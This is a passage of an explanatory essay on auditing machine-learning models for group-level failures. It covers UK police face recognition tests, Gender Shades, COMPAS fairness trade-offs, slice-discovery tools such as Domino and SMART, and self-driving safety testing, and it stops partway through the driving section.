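British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A program scores how similar each face is to the suspect's and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is an audit of that program.

The laboratory reported rates for Asian, Black and White people because these are the largest groups in the population and in arrest records. It reported no separate rate for the 24 of its 401 volunteers who described themselves as mixed or other.

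The volunteers stated their own ethnicity. Other auditors ask annotators to judge it from photographs, or use a stand-in such as country of birth. Random mistakes in the labels make the gap in error rates between groups look smaller. For example, if two groups of equal size have error rates of 2% and 10%, and a tenth of each group is mislabeled as the other, the auditor will measure 2.8% and 9.2%.

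A higher threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses, so the audit should use the threshold people will use in practice. A threshold chosen for one program doesn't carry over to another, because each program scores on its own scale. Essex Police nevertheless planned to set its live cameras at 0.6 or higher, a figure from a test of a different company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

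Accuracy is often the wrong thing to compare. In this invented example, a model screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 200 | 200 |
| Sick people the model misses | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy people the model flags | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 10% |

Healthy people in Group B are four times as likely to get a false alarm, and sick people in Group A are four times as likely to go untreated. Which error matters more depends on the use. In face recognition, a NIST scientist explained, a phone that fails to recognise its owner is a nuisance that a second attempt usually fixes, but a false positive in a search of many faces puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

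An auditor can also compare calibration, which means checking whether a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in each group. The choice of measure caused a long dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) recount the dispute in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. The developer replied that the program met other standards, including one closely related to calibration.

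Both sides could be right. Suppose a share *p* of a group reoffends, the program flags a share *d* of those people, and a share *v* of everyone it flags goes on to reoffend. Correct flags then make up *pd* of the group and false flags *pd*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing the false flags by the 1 − *p* who do not reoffend gives

false-positive rate = *d* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *d* and *v* are both 60% in two groups, but 50% of one group and 30% of the other reoffend, the false-positive rates are 40% and 17%. An imperfect program cannot equalise all three quantities while the groups reoffend at different rates, so the auditor has to decide which one matters. The auditor also needs to report each group's rate alongside the gap because, as Lopez-Paz and colleagues point out, a developer can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better.

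### Gender Shades

The best-known subgroup audit, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru made a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face with one of the six skin types that dermatologists use, then grouped the three lighter types together and the three darker types together.

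Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the companies had released new versions, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The last column gives the new error rate for darker-skinned women:

| Program | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
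| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

An audit by sex alone or skin type alone would have missed much of this. Face++, for example, did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

The retest also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests that being named publicly pushed the first three companies to improve, though five companies are too few to be sure. Those three also knew what the test looked like, so some of their improvement may have been specific to it.

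These results are no longer current, and they concern guessing a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising who someone is. However, Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting NIST to test face recognition by group.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

NIST's 2019 study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When programs compared two photographs, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. When programs searched 1.6 million police photographs, African American women had the highest false positive rates. The agency cautioned that not every program showed this pattern, and said that the most equitable programs were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST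 Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

The current test is NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose results were last updated in March 2025. For each program, NIST sets a threshold at which 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people are wrongly matched overall. It then calculates the false match rate for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Both people in a pair come from the same group, which makes them harder to tell apart than two people picked at random. NIST reports each program's lowest and highest rates and the ratio between them. Fixing the overall rate makes programs comparable, but a police force that uses another threshold will have different rates.

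### False matches in British police searches

The National Physical Laboratory tested the police program at several thresholds. It searched for each volunteer among about 180,000 custody photographs, 30,000 from each of six groups. It included the volunteer's photograph to measure detection and left it out to measure false positives, since any match would then be wrong.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
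|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct matches found, everyone** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **Searches with a false match** | | | | | |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
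| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches, but the program then found 99% of Asian men and only 83% of Black men. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 widens the gap between the rates for Black women and white men from 37 points to 63, but cuts the ratio of those rates from 24 to under 9. The same change can therefore look like a setback if a report gives only the gap, or an improvement if it gives only the ratio.

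The most quoted figure, that Black women get false matches almost 100 times as often as white women, comes from the 0.80 column. This ratio is very uncertain because the white women's rate is so low that it probably reflects a single false match. The Black women's rate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%, because the searches came from only 60 women and errors tended to recur for the same person. There is still strong evidence that Black women's rate is higher than Black men's (*p* < 0.001).

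Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and raised the threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, and that the chiefs soon lowered the threshold again after forces complained about lost leads. Nobody reported how many of the lost matches had been correct, so the two settings can't be compared fairly. The Home Office would not tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but its summary gives a detection rate of over 99% at the police setting, which in the table corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

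A false match harms the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect. How often this happens to each group depends partly on whom the police search for. When the laboratory weighted its searches to match arrest figures and used a threshold of 0.70, white men made up 29% of the top false matches and Black women 9%. But white men were 69% of the people arrested and Black women 1%, so Black women were still heavily over-represented.

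The Home Office has chosen a replacement from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new program made no errors for any group across a range of thresholds. Gaps between groups reappeared outside that range but were smaller. At a threshold that gave false matches in 2.0% of all searches, the rate for Black women was 3.8%, and the program still found every correct match.

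This is a large improvement on the same test. The test was easy, though, with good photographs of the same 401 people. Police pictures often come from security cameras, and the real database has about 100 times as many faces that could match by mistake. Zero false matches among 60 Black women is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, if each woman counts as one independent test.

The old program was still in use when the police inspectorate reported on these searches in 2026. Inspectors could not establish whether its bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, and they found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least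 nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches.

### How an audit can mislead

The laboratory's criteria count a program as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A program can therefore pass more easily in a small audit, which has less power to detect a difference. Two audits of the live cameras in Essex, both published in March 2026, show the problem. The laboratory found that the cameras recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men on a watchlist, and judged the difference not significant. University of Cambridge researchers found a significant difference in the same direction, with a recognition rate 14.2 percentage points higher for Black participants than for white ones, as ZDNet Korea's *영국 경찰, 인종 편향 논란에 '실시간 안면 인식' 사용 일시 중단* (2026) reports. The two estimates are fairly close, although news coverage presented them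 as contradictory.

Higher accuracy does not always benefit the group that gets it. One of the Cambridge researchers points out in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* that a Black offender who walks past these cameras is more likely to be caught than a white one.

A biased outcome label is a more serious problem, because the audit then compares the model's predictions with the wrong answers. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. An audit of the cost predictions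 would have found little wrong, since they were about equally accurate for both groups. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. If the program had treated equally sick patients equally, the share of Black patients among those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Audits of COMPAS have a similar weakness because they used rearrest as a sign of reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, more of its members will appear to have reoffended.

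Broad categories also hide differences. At a threshold of 0.80, the British police program had a false-match rate of 5.5% for Black people overall, but the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The "Asian" category combined people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other backgrounds, and the laboratory could hardly have analyzed them separately with 98 volunteers in all.

Measuring a gap accurately does not identify its cause. NIST suggests that missed matches can come from poor lighting of dark skin, or from a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. False matches occur even in excellent photographs, and one possible cause is too few faces from a group in the training data. Better lighting would therefore help with missed matches but do little about false ones. The British laboratory photographed all its volunteers in the same ways, so bad photography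 probably did not cause its false matches, but its results cannot show whether the training data did. A contrastive test that changed only the lighting in each picture could measure how much lighting contributes.

### Groups too small to measure

When an auditor cannot recruit enough people, one remedy is to pool information across related groups. The estimate for each group becomes a weighted average of its own accuracy and the average for all groups:

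estimate = *w* × own accuracy + (1 − *w*) × average accuracy, with *w* = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between groups, which the auditor estimates from all the groups together, and SE is the group's standard error. Suppose average accuracy is 90%, τ is 3 points, and a model is correct for 18 of the 25 people in one group, or 72%. The SE, calculated from the average accuracy, is 6 points, so *w* is 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 and the estimate is 86.4%. If the group had 400 people and the same 72% accuracy, *w* would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 75.6%.

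Pooling reduces the typical estimation error across many groups if the groups resemble one another. That assumption is weakest for a group that the model fails in an unusual way, which is the kind of group an audit is meant to find. If the 25 people in the example belong to a group whose true accuracy is 72%, the pooled estimate would hide most of the problem.

More elaborate versions estimate the error rate for a combined group from its parts, for example by adding an effect for being Black to an effect for being a woman. This method would predict false-match rates of 6.4% for Black women and 3.9% for Black men if applied to the British rates at 0.80, with each group weighted equally. The measured rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

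Another remedy is to create artificial test cases. Van Breugel and colleagues (2023) do this with a method called 3S in *Can You Rely on Your Model?*. They train a generator on the available test records, use it to produce as many labelled records for each small group as the largest group has, and score the model on those. To check the method, they gave it 2,100 real records and kept another 19,600 to measure the model's true performance on each group. Over ten repetitions, 3S estimated performance on small groups more accurately than the few real records alone did.

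The method assumes that the generator accurately reproduces the data, including the relation between a person's features and the right answer. A generator trained on only 20 people from a group fills in the rest from what it learned about everyone else. This makes the method another form of pooling, with assumptions that are harder to inspect. Producing more records reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the generator's mistakes, so 10,000 records from a bad generator would give a precise but wrong answer. The smallest groups are also the hardest to check. In their comparison of combined groups, van Breugel and colleagues left out any with fewer than 100 records because estimates of the true performance would have been unreliable.

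### Stress tests written by affected parties

In all these audits, the auditor decides which groups and errors matter. Lopez-Paz and colleagues, then at Meta, propose that everyone with an interest in a model should be able to write a stress test for it, including activists, journalists and the people it is used to assess. Each party would collect real examples, choose a measure and set a pass mark. The developer would run the model on every test and publish each result separately. A claim of fairness would apply only to the tests the model has passed.

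A party could test for a problem that no standard category describes, often without recording anyone's race or sex. A test can even consist of one example, since Lopez-Paz and colleagues consider a system unacceptable if it gives a non-human label to a single photograph of a person. Parties can also keep their examples secret so that developers cannot train on them, but developers then learn less about what went wrong.

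Lopez-Paz and colleagues did not try the scheme on a real system and acknowledge several obstacles. Outsiders usually cannot query a bank's lending model, and may face legal trouble if they send many queries to someone else's system. A dishonest party could submit fabricated or mislabelled examples to make a model fail. A developer could quietly replace the model after a complaint. The researchers suggest that developers attach a cryptographic signature to each prediction to link it to a particular version of the model, but an independent expert would still have to confirm that the signed version was the one in use.

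The parties' demands may also conflict. In the COMPAS dispute, one party could require equal false-positive rates across groups and another could require that a high-risk flag mean the same thing for each group. The formula above shows that an imperfect model may be unable to satisfy both. Lopez-Paz and colleagues leave such conflicts to discussion and deliberately offer no way to combine the results into one score. They also give no rule for deciding whose test should prevail, so the developer may end up choosing. Collecting good examples also takes time and money, which the people a model treats worst may not have.

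## Automated search for groups where a model fails

In slice discovery, a program searches labelled test data for groups on which a model does badly. It can find failures in groups that nobody thought to name, which an audit of named groups would miss. Unlike OODSelect, slice discovery needs only one trained model.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires that the average loss in a slice exceed the overall average by at least a chosen margin, and that the slice be as coherent as possible, so that a person can tell what its members have in common. Without the coherence requirement, the task would be trivial, because the set of all the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100%. The search also needs data kept out of training, since modern networks make few errors on their training data.

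### Searching the columns of a table

Coherence is easy to achieve in a table, where a slice can be defined by values in the columns, such as "male, with a doctorate". Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe a program called Slice Finder in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. Their example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000:

| Slice | People | Average loss | Effect size |
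|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The effect size compares the slice with everyone outside it, relative to how much the loss varies from person to person:

φ = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside)/√(σ²<sub>inside</sub> + σ²<sub>outside</sub>)

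The model's loss is higher for professionals than for men, but the effect size is smaller. This is because men are compared with women, for whom the loss is very low, while professionals are compared with a group that includes many of the men.

The program begins with slices defined by a single condition. It keeps those with an effect size above the user's threshold and tests them for statistical significance, starting with the largest. At a threshold of 0.25, it would test men and people with doctorates. The program then adds a second condition to the slices it rejected, producing slices such as professionals over 50, and continues until it has as many slices as the user asked for. If it has already reported men, it never examines men with doctorates, because they are part of a reported slice. This keeps the results short and readable, but the program can miss a severe failure in a small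 group that is part of a larger group with a milder failure.

Nobody knows in advance how many tests the search will run, so the usual corrections for multiple testing are awkward to apply. Slice Finder uses α-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test, and adds some back whenever a test finds a significant difference.

Chung and colleagues planted failures by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen slices. Slice Finder's search located these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which divides the data into separate parts and so cannot return overlapping slices. Grouping similar rows into clusters worked worst. On real data, the clusters had an average effect size of about zero, because rows can be similar without the model failing on them.

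### Clustering images

Unlike a table, an image has no columns that a search can use to define groups. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays often rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. They tend to fail on patients without one, including those who have not yet had treatment. A hospital may not have recorded which X-rays show a drain, so a tester cannot simply select those X-rays.

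*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with a method of the same name. The method first converts each image to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. The embeddings come from a network such as CLIP, which learned from captions to place images and phrases in the same space, so a picture of a bird ends up close to the phrase "a bird".

Domino then clusters the images while taking the model's errors into account. It assumes that each slice *j* has its own typical embedding, mix of correct labels and mix of predictions, and looks for the slices that make the data most probable. In symbols, it maximises

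Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log Σ<sub>*j*</sub> P(*j*) × P(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>|*j*) × P(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>|*j*)<sup>γ</sup> × P(*ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub>|*j*)<sup>γ</sup>

where *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the embedding of image *i*, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> its correct label and *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> the model's prediction. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary clustering. Suppose a bird detector reports birds in some pictures of empty sky. Ordinary clustering might put all the skies together, whether the detector was right or wrong about them. A larger γ separates the empty skies that the detector mistook for birds. If γ is too large, all the false alarms end up in one slice, whatever the pictures show.

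In the last step, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the slice's embeddings, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a slice of collapsed-lung cases would probably be "collapsed lung", which the tester already knows.

A simpler method, PlaneSpot, reduces the tested model's internal representation of each image to two numbers, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the images by these three numbers. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors in 50 images scores 0.4 × 20 = 8 and ranks above one with 8 errors in 10, which scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

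### Scores on planted failures

Nobody has a complete list of the groups on which a real model fails, so researchers usually test these methods on planted failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they chose a group and made it rare in the training data, gave it a misleading correlation with the label, or mislabeled some of its members. They took the ten examples that a method placed most confidently in a slice and counted how many belonged to the planted group, a measure called precision-at-10.

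Domino identified the planted group in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first, out of thousands of phrases, in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of failure. But when the failure came from a misleading correlation, its clustering step did worse on photographs than a simple baseline that sorted them only by correct label and prediction. Sorting by type of error is nearly enough to find the group when a model relies heavily on such a correlation. For example, if a model relies heavily on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be in patients without drains.

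Scoring only ten images also leaves the rest of a slice unchecked. A method could get a perfect score by returning ten zebras with people beside them even if the model fails on all zebras. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), who developed PlaneSpot, therefore use a stricter score in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. A returned slice counts towards a planted group if at least 80% of its images belong to that group. The method is counted as finding the group if such slices together cover at least 80% of it.

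They tested four methods on artificial pictures of simple shapes, with models they had trained to fail on one to three chosen combinations. They then repeated the test on photographs, with both thresholds lowered to 50%:

| Method | Planted groups found, shapes | Returned slices matching no planted group, shapes | Planted groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
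| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method found fewer groups in the photographs, even with the easier thresholds. The methods also did worse when a model had several planted failures, often because they merged two failures into one slice. In the photographs, narrow groups such as elephants with people were harder to find than broad ones such as zebras. A real model may well have many narrow failures, so even the figures in the last column could overstate how well the methods work in practice. Plumb and colleagues planted their failures by mislabelling training pictures, and they acknowledge that natural failures may differ.

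Researchers have still not agreed on how to score these methods. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that there is no standard procedure and that real error slices have no ground truth. *CB-SLICE* (2026) still uses precision-at-10 and a second measure of how well the slices match, and compares its method with others, including Domino and Spotlight. In *HiBug2*, the researchers repaired one slice and rechecked the others. Their results suggest that slices with different descriptions can have the same underlying fault, so a list of 30 slices may contain far fewer than 30 problems.

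*GH-ESD* (2025) defines a slice by scoring how well each object in an image fits a description, from 0 to 1, rather than by placing each object inside or outside a group. The description counts as a systematic failure if errors increase steadily with the score. This suits a property such as "partly hidden", which has no natural cut-off.

### From a slice to a correct description

A cluster of images is of little use until someone works out what the images have in common. If a company wrongly believes that snow makes its cars miss stop signs, it might waste months collecting snowy pictures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices help people correctly describe where a model fails.

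Researchers trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The two tools produced 40 slices. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more by picking the network's errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, without knowing where they came from, and described the group on which they thought the network did badly. Each slice went to three students, which gave 180 descriptions.

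The researchers then looked for more photographs that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the figure for that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions:

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Standard error | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
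|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. PlaneSpot's 14-point advantage has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The study still gives some reason to distrust rankings based on planted failures, because PlaneSpot had beaten Domino on those. The researchers had less reason than most to favour Domino, as several of them had developed PlaneSpot. One weakness is that the photographs used for checking came from the same collection the tools had searched, so some could have been in the original slices.

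In this study, the number of images that fitted a description had almost no relation to whether the description was correct (rank correlation 0.06), although earlier researchers had often treated such coherence as a sign of a good slice. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

A likely reason is that the tools look for errors. Suppose a model is correct on 180 of 200 photographs of zebras with people, and equally accurate on photographs of other zebras. A tool might group the 20 mistakes into one slice. All 20 would fit the description "zebras with people", which would wrongly suggest that the model does worse on those photographs than on other zebras.

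People also interpret the same slice differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the tools' slices, such as one that all three described as broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. A team could treat each description as a separate hypothesis to check. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which concerns failures of language models, likewise treats slice-discovery methods as sources of candidates. It requires testers to keep validation separate from any search that used the model's errors.

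### Chest drains and ECG cables

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) tested a hypothesis about why models for reading chest X-rays perform differently for men and women. Earlier studies had found this difference even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Researchers had suspected anatomy, but a test had ruled out one possible cause, the shadow cast by the breasts.

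Olesen and colleagues clustered the X-rays and compared the clusters on which a model for collapsed lungs did best and worst. The clusters differed in how many X-rays showed a chest drain. The model predicted a collapsed lung with higher confidence when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung. In one dataset, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When the researchers built a test set in which drains were equally common in both sexes, the gap in performance between men and women was no longer significant.

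This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, though some of the gap may have remained. An audit by sex would have measured the gap correctly but not explained it. Training on more X-rays of one sex would not have removed the shortcut.

The same search suggested a new shortcut in a model for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The researchers took the clusters where the model performed best and worst, separately for patients with and without the condition, and looked at 100 X-rays from each. Among patients without the condition, ECG cables were visible in 95% of the X-rays from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among patients with it, they were visible in 50% from the worst and 99% from the best. This pattern would be expected if the model treated cables as a sign of disease. The researchers, who were not radiologists, labelled the cables themselves, and the search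 meant they had only 400 X-rays to label. Comparing the model's predictions on the same images with and without the cables would be more conclusive.

### Asking a language model where to look

All these searches start from the data, whereas context-aware testing, introduced by Rauba and colleagues, starts from general knowledge about the task. Their program, SMART, gives a language model a short description of the task and the dataset, including its column names. The language model proposes groups on which the tested model is likely to fail and gives a reason for each. It then turns each proposal into a rule that selects rows from the table. SMART compares accuracy on those rows with the average and lists the results in a report.

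These are three proposals for a medical dataset:

| Proposed weakness | Rule | Difference in accuracy | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients | Age 72 or over | 19.4 points | < 0.001 | Supported |
| Patients with multiple illnesses | Two or more other conditions | 2.7 points | 0.90 | Not supported |
| Patients under conservative management | Treatment recorded as conservative | 20.0 points | < 0.001 | Supported |

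The first two were proposed for almost the same reason, that complicated health makes prediction harder, but the data supported only one. Checking against the data is essential because a language model can produce a plausible reason for nearly any group. A lack of support doesn't rule out a problem, though. The dataset may contain too few patients with several illnesses to reveal it, or it may begin at four conditions instead of two.

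Rauba and colleagues compared SMART with programs that search only the data, including Slice Finder. They added columns of random numbers to five real datasets and counted how often these columns appeared in the definitions of the reported slices. The data-only programs often used them, and did so more as the number of random columns grew. SMART consistently left them out. This is an advantage in tables with many irrelevant columns, but the test favors SMART because its language model can rule out columns with no apparent connection to the task. The test does not measure false alarms about plausible columns such as age.

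To measure how often each method missed a failing group, they simulated data on reoffending and damaged a model's predictions for one to three groups out of five. SMART missed none of the affected groups when there was one and 38% when there were three. The corresponding figures were 5% and 72% for DivExplorer and 25% and 70% for SliceLine, two programs that use only the data. However, the simulated data had only five columns (gender, race, age, income and education), and almost any language model would suggest checking those first.

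Another comparison, on prostate cancer data, shows how much the check contributes. With a logistic regression as the tested model, SMART's top slice had an accuracy gap of 37 percentage points on new data. Without the check, SMART's gap was 17 points, less than SliceLine's 26. Slice Finder's gap was only 1 point, but the comparison put Slice Finder at a disadvantage because it prefers large slices to extreme ones.

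SMART is weakest where the language model lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose one ward leaves its blood samples overnight before testing them, which spoils the readings, and the table identifies the ward only as "unit 7". A language model would have no basis for proposing unit 7, whereas Slice Finder would test it in its first round, like every other value. SMART would also miss the metal token on the X-rays in an earlier example, because no column records it. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that SMART depends on meaningful column names. They used GPT-4, and current models have far more knowledge, but even a better model would lack an unwritten fact about one hospital. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of search. SMART adds little to the cost, which the researchers estimate at less than 50 US cents for 100 hypotheses.

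### Selecting text by meaning

A proposed group is hard to check if no column in the dataset identifies its members. Suppose a tester notices that a model for detecting abusive comments has flagged a few harmless comments about Muslims. To find out whether this is a pattern, the tester needs many more comments on the subject. A search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss those that don't use either word.

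*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that finds the texts in a dataset that match a user's description. The user supplies a word or phrase, and a language model turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is related to Muslims. The tool can add a few labelled examples to clarify the question. A language model then answers the question for every text, and the texts with a "yes" form the group, or slice. Yang and colleagues also looked at 20 popular projects on a website for sharing model evaluations. Nearly all the slices in those projects relied on existing labels or simple properties such as length, which suggests that people mostly test groups that are easy to select.

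Yang and colleagues report that the slices are accurate enough to reveal where models do badly. Selection mistakes usually make a gap look smaller, as mislabelled groups do in an audit. The slice also depends on how the language model interprets the phrase, which is a harder problem. One comment that SemSlicer selected for "Muslim" was a complaint about Turkey's governing party, which many readers would say is about politics. The tester needs to read a sample of the slice before drawing conclusions from it.

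### Ranking possible shortcuts before training

The methods described so far need a trained model. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) instead examine the dataset for attributes that any model trained on it might exploit. Their successor method, G-AUDIT, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, also ranks a dataset's attributes by how easily a model could exploit them.

An attribute such as a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion is dangerous only if it has two properties. It must carry information about the diagnosis, which Pavlak and colleagues call utility, and a network must be able to detect it in the image. They measure the utility of an attribute *A* for a label *Y* by mutual information:

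MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*A*)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half the lesions in a dataset are malignant, and rulers appear in 80% of the malignant pictures and 20% of the benign ones. The uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit before checking for a ruler and 0.72 bits after, so the ruler's utility is 0.28 bits. An attribute unrelated to the diagnosis would have a utility of zero.

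To measure detectability, Pavlak and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute from the image. They showed that the network's raw accuracy can mislead by testing an invented attribute. They left the images unchanged and labelled the attribute "present" or "absent" at random, but made "present" more likely for malignant lesions. Networks still predicted the attribute better than chance because they could recognise malignancy, which was correlated with the label. The researchers therefore measure how much the prediction reveals about the attribute among images with the same diagnosis. This measure correctly showed that the invented attribute was undetectable.

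The researchers then added real marks to the pictures, including noise and image compression. They tested 36 combinations of mark and strength of association with malignancy, and the method detected the mark in 32. The other four involved very light compression, which had almost no effect on the models trained with it. Attributes with higher utility generally did more damage when the researchers reversed the attributes' relation to the diagnosis. Among attributes with equal utility, those that were easier to detect did more damage.

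In HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 skin images, the method ranked the source of the image first among the original attributes, followed by skin type, rulers and surgical ink. The images came from two sites, so a model could rely on the site as the pneumonia detector relied on the hospital. A high rank shows only that a model could take a shortcut, but it gives a tester a reason to compare accuracy by site before checking for rulers or ink. The ranking omits attributes that nobody recorded.

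## Simulated adverse scenarios

About 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To show that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer could run them on public roads until they had gone far enough without a death. Kalra and Paddock (2016) work out the distance in *Driving to Safety*. They use the equation behind the rule of three, with each mile as one test:

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

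A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, and a single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Stronger claims take longer:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures seen) | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
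| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone cannot demonstrate that self-driving cars are safe before release. A large fleet can collect the necessary miles after release, as Waymo has done, but the cars are already carrying the public by then.

Simulation can also show what would have followed a different decision, which a fixed test set of recorded drives cannot. This matters for driving because a car that brakes late changes what happens next, whereas a model that reads X-rays gives one answer per image.

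### From a description to one run

The designer of a driving test starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is meant for. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware at the University of Michigan. Their domain was US city streets with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather, so the results don't show how Autoware drives at night or in snow.

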